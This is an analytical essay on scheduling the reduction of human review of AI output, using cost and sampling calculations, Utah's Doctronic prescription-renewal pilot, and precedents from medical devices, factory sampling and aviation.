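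The argument for a stricter standard is based on accountability. A patient or litigant can ask a professional to explain a decision and can seek a remedy if the professional was careless, but a low average error rate provides neither an explanation nor a remedy. Courts penalise lawyers for citations a model invented, however accurate the model is on average. One model's mistake can also reach thousands of people before anyone notices.

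Relative performance is the better guide to which choice will harm the fewest people, as long as the comparison covers shared and catastrophic errors. It doesn't determine who should be accountable for the remaining errors. Accountability can justify a check that costs more than it saves, but only if the reviewer has the time and sources to find mistakes. The doctors in Biro's study were responsible for every reply they sent, and most of them still let errors through. At an error rate of 0.5%, the $5 check from the first example prevents an average of $2 of losses per answer, so a court or hospital that keeps it is paying a net $3 per answer to have someone accountable.

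## Scheduling the expansion of delegation

An organisation that knows its model's error rate, and the rate below which checking is no longer worthwhile, still has to decide when to check less. It needs a set of delegation stages, from checking every output to checking a small sample, and rules for moving between them. It can move on a planned date because it expects models to have improved by then, or it can wait until its own audits justify the move. It is better to combine the two by using the forecast to prepare for the next stage but moving only when the audits support it. However, developers now replace models faster than most offices can collect the audit evidence.

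### By date, by evidence, or both

Setting dates in advance for expanding delegation is practical because budgets, contracts and training take months to arrange, and accuracy has risen steadily enough for a rough forecast. Waiting also costs money. Suppose an office handles 2,000 cases a month and always checks the 200 that are high-risk. As before, a check costs $5 and catches 80% of errors, and an error costs $500. If the model is wrong on 0.5% of the 1,800 routine cases, each check prevents an average of $2 in losses, so it costs $3 more than it saves. Checking a tenth of the routine cases instead of all of them removes 1,620 checks and saves a net $4,860 a month.

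If the model is really wrong on 4% of those cases, each omitted check costs the office $11, or $17,820 a month. The office therefore has to be fairly sure before it moves:

break-even probability = 17,820 ÷ (17,820 + 4,860) = 79%

A date rarely justifies that much confidence, since half of the ten model changes examined earlier raised the wrong-answer rate. The calculation favors an early move more if the office would notice its mistake within a month, because excessive caution can waste $4,860 every month for years. The calculation doesn't apply to harm that money can't repair.

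An office that bases each stage of expansion on evidence doesn't have to rely on a forecast. The trend line's prediction of GPT-6 Astra's share of wrong answers was off by nearly half, and the next error could be in the other direction. But an office that does nothing until the evidence arrives will then spend months finding auditors and rewriting procedures.

Under the mixed plan, the office uses the forecast for steps it can reverse cheaply. It books experts for an audit, collects test cases, buys software that logs every answer and trains people to work from samples. It keeps all its checks and reviewers until results on its own cases show that the model is good enough.

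### Utah's prescription renewals

Utah is testing a staged plan of this kind. Since January 2026 its residents have been able to renew about 190 medicines for $4 each through Doctronic, an AI service, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026). Despite its name, Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) is the signed contract. It has three phases:

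| Phase | Patients | What doctors review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
| 2 | Next 1,000 | Every renewal, afterwards |
| 3 | Everyone after that | 5–10% of renewals each month |

Medical Economics (2026) reported that doctors must review 250 decisions in each drug class, but the contract requires reviews for only 250 patients in all. The contract's list of medicines has at least nine classes, so reviewing 250 decisions in each would take at least 2,250 reviews. If doctors found no errors in 250 cases from one class, they could put the error rate for that class below 1.2%. If only 12 of the 250 cases came from that class, its error rate could be as high as 22% even if doctors found no errors.

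The contract requires Doctronic to track measures such as how often doctors agree with the AI, but it sets no passing scores. In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the state's medical licensing board asked officials to suspend the pilot. Officials refused in the Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), on the grounds that a doctor still reviewed every renewal. They promised that the company would have to demonstrate "consistent safety" in each phase before the next began, but they set no numerical threshold for it. Officials have used that discretion cautiously so far. The pilot was still in its first phase after seven months, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*.

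In the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctor agreed with 91% of those recommendations. A second doctor reviewed the other 9%, and at least one of the two doctors approved 97% of the recommended renewals. The second review could raise the 91% approval rate but not lower it, because it didn't include renewals the first doctor had approved. If another doctor had reviewed those too and queried 9% of them, both doctors would have approved only 83% of the recommended renewals.

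Agreement between the AI and doctors doesn't establish that a renewal is safe, as the American College of Physicians argued in a letter about the pilot. The doctors judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered. Researchers cited by Nonalgorithmic found no evidence in the public documents that the system can access laboratory results or doctors' notes. If a blood test would have ruled out a renewal, the AI and the reviewer could both miss it. An audit for a gate (the test a model must pass to enter the next stage) should therefore give reviewers the patient's full record.

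By the end of September the service had received 2,317 requests and completed fewer than 600 of them. Both reviewing doctors disagreed with the AI on 13 renewals with safety concerns, which is more than 2% of completed renewals if all 13 were completed. At fewer than 67 completed renewals a month, the second phase alone would take at least 15 months, but the contract lasts 12 months, with one possible extension of up to 12 more. The third phase would provide little evidence at this volume, because a tenth of about 257 monthly requests is only 26 cases, and finding no errors in 26 cases rules out only error rates above 11%.

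The phases' patient counts also do not restart when the system changes. Doctors considered 31% of the AI's refusals too cautious, and Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more. The system would then approve renewals that it previously refused, so its record of safe approvals would not cover them.

Utah shows how an organisation can scale back delegation without ending it. State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the licensing board, lists one drug removed from the programme and outside validation added for the company's data. The harm done by waiting is harder to judge. Doctronic's other co-founder, Matt Pavelle, attributes 125,000 preventable deaths a year in the United States to people not taking their medication, and about 30% of the problem to difficulty in getting prescriptions. But about three months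 into the pilot, Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents and no robust evidence of benefits. The state had planned to measure most of the benefits in later phases, and until it does, officials can't use the pilot to judge how much good they forgo by being cautious. The state has meanwhile widened the programme. *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health* (Vaidya, 2026) reported three more pilots that could eventually run without human review.

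### Medical devices, factories and aircraft

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) already lets manufacturers change some medical software without filing a new application each time. The manufacturer submits a predetermined change control plan, which the FDA reviews along with the device. Later changes that the plan covers need no new marketing application, according to the law firm Ballard Spahr. Under an earlier version of the FDA's guidance, the plan describes the intended changes, the method for developing and validating them, and their likely effects, according to Vecchione's *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*. The FDA issued the current version, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, in August 2025.

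An office can copy the habit of writing the tests before the new model arrives, when nobody yet has a reason to want it to pass. It can't copy the rest, because a device manufacturer knows what it is going to change, while a customer of OpenAI or Google usually learns of a change when the new model appears, and then with few details.

ISO 2859-1, an international standard for sampling goods in batches, sets rules for moving between normal, tightened and reduced inspection. Under its 1999 edition, an inspector goes from normal to tightened inspection when two of five or fewer consecutive batches fail, and back to normal when five in a row pass. If five batches fail during tightened inspection, acceptance stops until the supplier improves. Reduced inspection requires 10 to 15 good batches in a row, because each adds two or three points toward a required score of 30, and one failed batch ends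 reduced inspection.

These rules make trust slow to gain and quick to lose, which also suits AI output. But they assume that the same process produces every batch. With monthly batches, a model needs 10 to 15 months to qualify for reduced inspection. With weekly batches it needs 10 to 15 weeks, which is still longer than the gap between some model releases.

Aviation regulators let twin-engine airliners fly routes far from an airport only if their engines have a low measured rate of in-flight shutdowns. US rules set the limit for the world fleet at 0.05 shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours for routes up to 120 minutes from an airport, 0.02 for up to 180 minutes and 0.01 beyond that. Demonstrating the 180-minute rate would take about 150,000 engine-hours even with no shutdowns. Because the record combines hours from every airline that uses the same engine, a hundred twin-engine aircraft that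 each fly 4,000 hours a year can supply that total in about ten weeks.

Offices can't easily pool evidence like this, because they give the same model different work. Language models are also replaced quickly, while engines of one type stay in service for decades. And crews always notice an engine shutdown, but a wrong date in a memo may never be noticed. Still, aviation has a precedent for approving a new design quickly. In 1995 the US regulator approved the Boeing 777 to fly up to 180 minutes from a diversion airport before it had carried paying passengers, based on a design and test programme that included 1,000 flights. A new model could likewise earn some trust from tests before it has a service record, provided the tests resemble the work.

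### Rules that limit the available stages

Even with good evidence, an organisation may not be allowed to check an AI system's output less. *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (Nonalgorithmic, 2026) describes a draft law that Utah's AI office published in November 2026. The draft sorts clinical AI by when a clinician reviews its output. An assistive system takes no clinical action until a licensed provider decides. A directive system acts under an approved protocol before anyone reviews the action. An integrated autonomous system diagnoses, treats or prescribes without meaningful review. Directive and autonomous systems could operate only under a temporary agreement with the state, like Doctronic's.

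Under the draft law, a review isn't meaningful if it covers only a sample of outputs, if it happens after the output has reached the patient, or if the clinician has too many outputs to review or too little time. The second and third phases of Doctronic's pilot would both lack meaningful review under these definitions. Hospitals would also have to record which version of each tool they run, information that most court records of invented citations lack.

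The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512 (2024) gives lawyers more discretion by making the amount of checking depend on the tool and the task. A lawyer who has tested a tool on a smaller set of contracts and found its summaries accurate need not reread every contract when using it to summarise many. The opinion gives no sample size or pass mark, and lawyers remain responsible for what they submit to a court. Newsrooms have tended to keep reviewing all AI output. The Associated Press's 2023 guidance, for example, told staff to treat any such output as unvetted source material.

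### Evidence that expires with the model

Showing that a model's error rate is below 0.1% takes 3,000 checked cases with no errors. An office with 2,000 cases a month would need six weeks to collect them if experts checked every case, and 15 months if they checked a tenth. OpenAI released new flagship models in July, September and November 2026. If the office had upgraded each time and checked a tenth of its cases, it would have collected about 400 error-free cases from each model, enough to show only that the error rate was below 0.75%.

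The next table gives the lowest limit the office could demonstrate before a model's replacement, assuming that it never found an error.

| Share of cases checked | New model every 2 months | Same model for 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.08% | 0.01% |
| 25% | 0.3% | 0.05% |
| 10% | 0.75% | 0.13% |

High-risk work is even harder to clear for delegation. The office has only 200 such cases a month, so reviewing 3,000 would take 15 months even if it checked every one, and a single error could still make a good model fail.

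For routine work, the office seldom needs a limit as low as 0.1%. Given the costs above, checking is more expensive than the errors it prevents when fewer than 1.25% of answers are wrong, and the office can show within weeks that a model meets that limit. The office should first set the threshold from the cost of an error, then find out whether it can collect the evidence in time. If it can't, the work stays under full review, even if the model looks promising.

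### A schedule for 2,000 cases a month

This schedule keeps the 200 high-risk cases under full review throughout and changes only the checking of the 1,800 routine ones.

| Stage | Checks per month | Gate for entering | Trigger for stepping back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full review | 2,000 | None | None |
| Quarter sample | 650 (200 high-risk, 450 routine) | At most 2 errors in 630 random routine cases | 8 or more errors in a month's 450 |
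| Tenth sample | 380 (200 high-risk, 180 routine) | At most 2 errors in 1,260 further cases, on the same model | 4 or more errors in a month's 180 |

Two errors in 630 cases put the upper limit on the error rate at 1%. If the experts catch 80% of errors, the limit rises to 1.25%, which matches the threshold. The office can audit 630 of its 1,800 routine cases within the first month.

The gate for the tenth sample halves the limit, to about 0.6%, because a smaller sample is slower to reveal a decline. Suppose the error rate rises from 0.5% to 2% and reviewers catch every error in the sample. The quarter sample then has a 68% chance of setting off its trigger in the first month, compared with 48% for the tenth sample. Under the tenth sample, about 32 wrong answers a month would go out unread until the trigger went off. At that stage, a model with a steady error rate of 0.5% would set off a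 false alarm in about one month out of 75.

At 450 routine cases a month, it takes nearly three months to accumulate the 1,260 cases for the last gate. An office that replaced its model every two months would never reach the tenth sample under these rules, so it would need to either keep each model longer or count some of the old model's record toward the new one's.

At $5 each, the checks cost $10,000 a month under full review, $3,250 with the one-quarter sample and $1,900 with the one-tenth sample. Moving from full review to the one-quarter sample brings most of the saving, so an office that finds the second gate too slow can keep that sample and forgo only $1,350 a month.

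One critical error, such as an invented case in a document that left the office, should return that kind of task to full review the same day, whatever the monthly counts show, while staff investigate. The office should also reduce delegation when it changes the prompt, the document collection or the search tool, or when reviewers start missing many more of the planted errors. If reviewers are missing more planted errors, the sample may look clean only because they aren't reading it properly. After any reduction in delegation, the model has to pass the gate again on new cases.

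### Passing trust to a successor

A pinned version is a dated copy of a model that the developer agrees not to change. An office that checks a tenth of its cases can lower its limit from 0.75% to 0.13% by staying on one for a year. The contract should specify how long the developer will keep the version running and how much notice it will give. Search results, documents and users' questions still change while the version is pinned. Pinning also means going without improvements. If a new model would cut the error rate from 1% to 0.5%, an office that checks a tenth of its routine cases and stays with the old one lets through about eight more wrong answers a month, at a cost of about $4,000.

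When the office wants to switch models, it can do a quick first screen with a fixed test set, which might hold 500 past cases with answers verified by experts. The cases should be a random sample of past work, and the office should keep them from the developer. If the successor gets all 500 right, the upper limit on its error rate for cases of that kind is 0.6%. Cases that the old model failed should go on a separate list, because they make any replacement look better by comparison, as SimpleQA's questions did. Laws and guidelines change, so someone has to update the answers and record each update as a break in the series.

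Running the old and new models side by side on live cases is slower but more informative. For short answers that software can compare, experts need to read only the cases in which the models differ, because an error the two share counts equally against both. Suppose the models differ on 120 of a month's 2,000 cases. In 10 of those the new model is right and the old one wrong, in 3 it is the other way round, and in the remaining 107 both are right in different words or both are wrong. The change in the error rate is

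(3 − 10) ÷ 2,000 = −0.35 points

If the models were equally reliable, a split at least this favourable to the new one would happen about 5% of the time. That is reasonable evidence that the new model is no worse, so it can take over the old model's stage after 120 expert readings instead of 2,000. However, anything the original audit missed would also be missed for the new model. Long documents are harder to compare, because two good memos on the same question always differ.

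Without a parallel run, an office can base the credit on how much past releases got worse. The largest increase among the ten changes examined earlier multiplied the wrong-answer rate by 2.1, and if those ten are typical, the next change has about a 9% chance of exceeding it. A cautious office would therefore multiply the old model's limit by 2.1 to get the new model's limit. If the old model was at the tenth sample with a limit of 0.6%, the new limit would be about 1.3%, close to what the quarter sample requires. If it was at the quarter sample with a limit of 1.25%, the new limit would be 2.6%, which means full review. In practice, the office can simply move back one stage at each upgrade. The 2.1 comes from public tests of answers from memory, so an office should replace it with its own figure once it has been through several upgrades. It should give no credit when the developer changes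 or the model is used for a new kind of task.

Multiplying the limit by 2.1 is the same as counting each of the old model's clean cases as slightly less than half a case. Credit from earlier models shrinks again at every release, so it never adds up to much. With a new model every two months and a tenth of cases checked, the inherited and new cases together never exceed the equivalent of

400 × 2.1 ÷ 1.1 = 764 clean cases

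That gives a limit of about 0.4%. To reach 0.1% by the end of each model's two months, the office would have to check about 39% of its cases indefinitely and find no errors. If the office needs a limit of 0.1%, keeping one version for a year takes much less checking than following every release.

### Keeping people able to take the work back

A trigger works only if enough reviewers are available when it goes off. If a check takes ten minutes, full review needs 333 hours of work a month and the tenth sample needs 63. An office that has cut its reviewing staff to match the tenth sample can't find people to cover the other 270 hours within a week. It can keep trained reviewers in other jobs, pay an outside firm to be on call, or keep the previous model available as a fallback if that model had met the requirements for its stage. If it has none of these, it should be ready to accept fewer cases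 for a while.

People also have to be able to do the work without the model, and that ability may fade. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had begun using AI to find growths during colonoscopies. In colonoscopies done without AI, doctors found at least one precancerous growth 28.4% of the time before the centres introduced it and 22.4% of the time afterwards. The study wasn't a randomised trial, so a change in patients or workload could explain part of the drop.

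The office can set aside 40 cases a month, or 2%, for staff to do from scratch, rotating them so that everyone gets some of the difficult ones. At 40 minutes a case, this takes about 27 hours a month. The office can also add the finished cases to the test set and use them to measure how often people get the same work wrong, which it needs to know when comparing the model with a person. A week of full review once or twice a year would show whether the reserve staff can cover the work.
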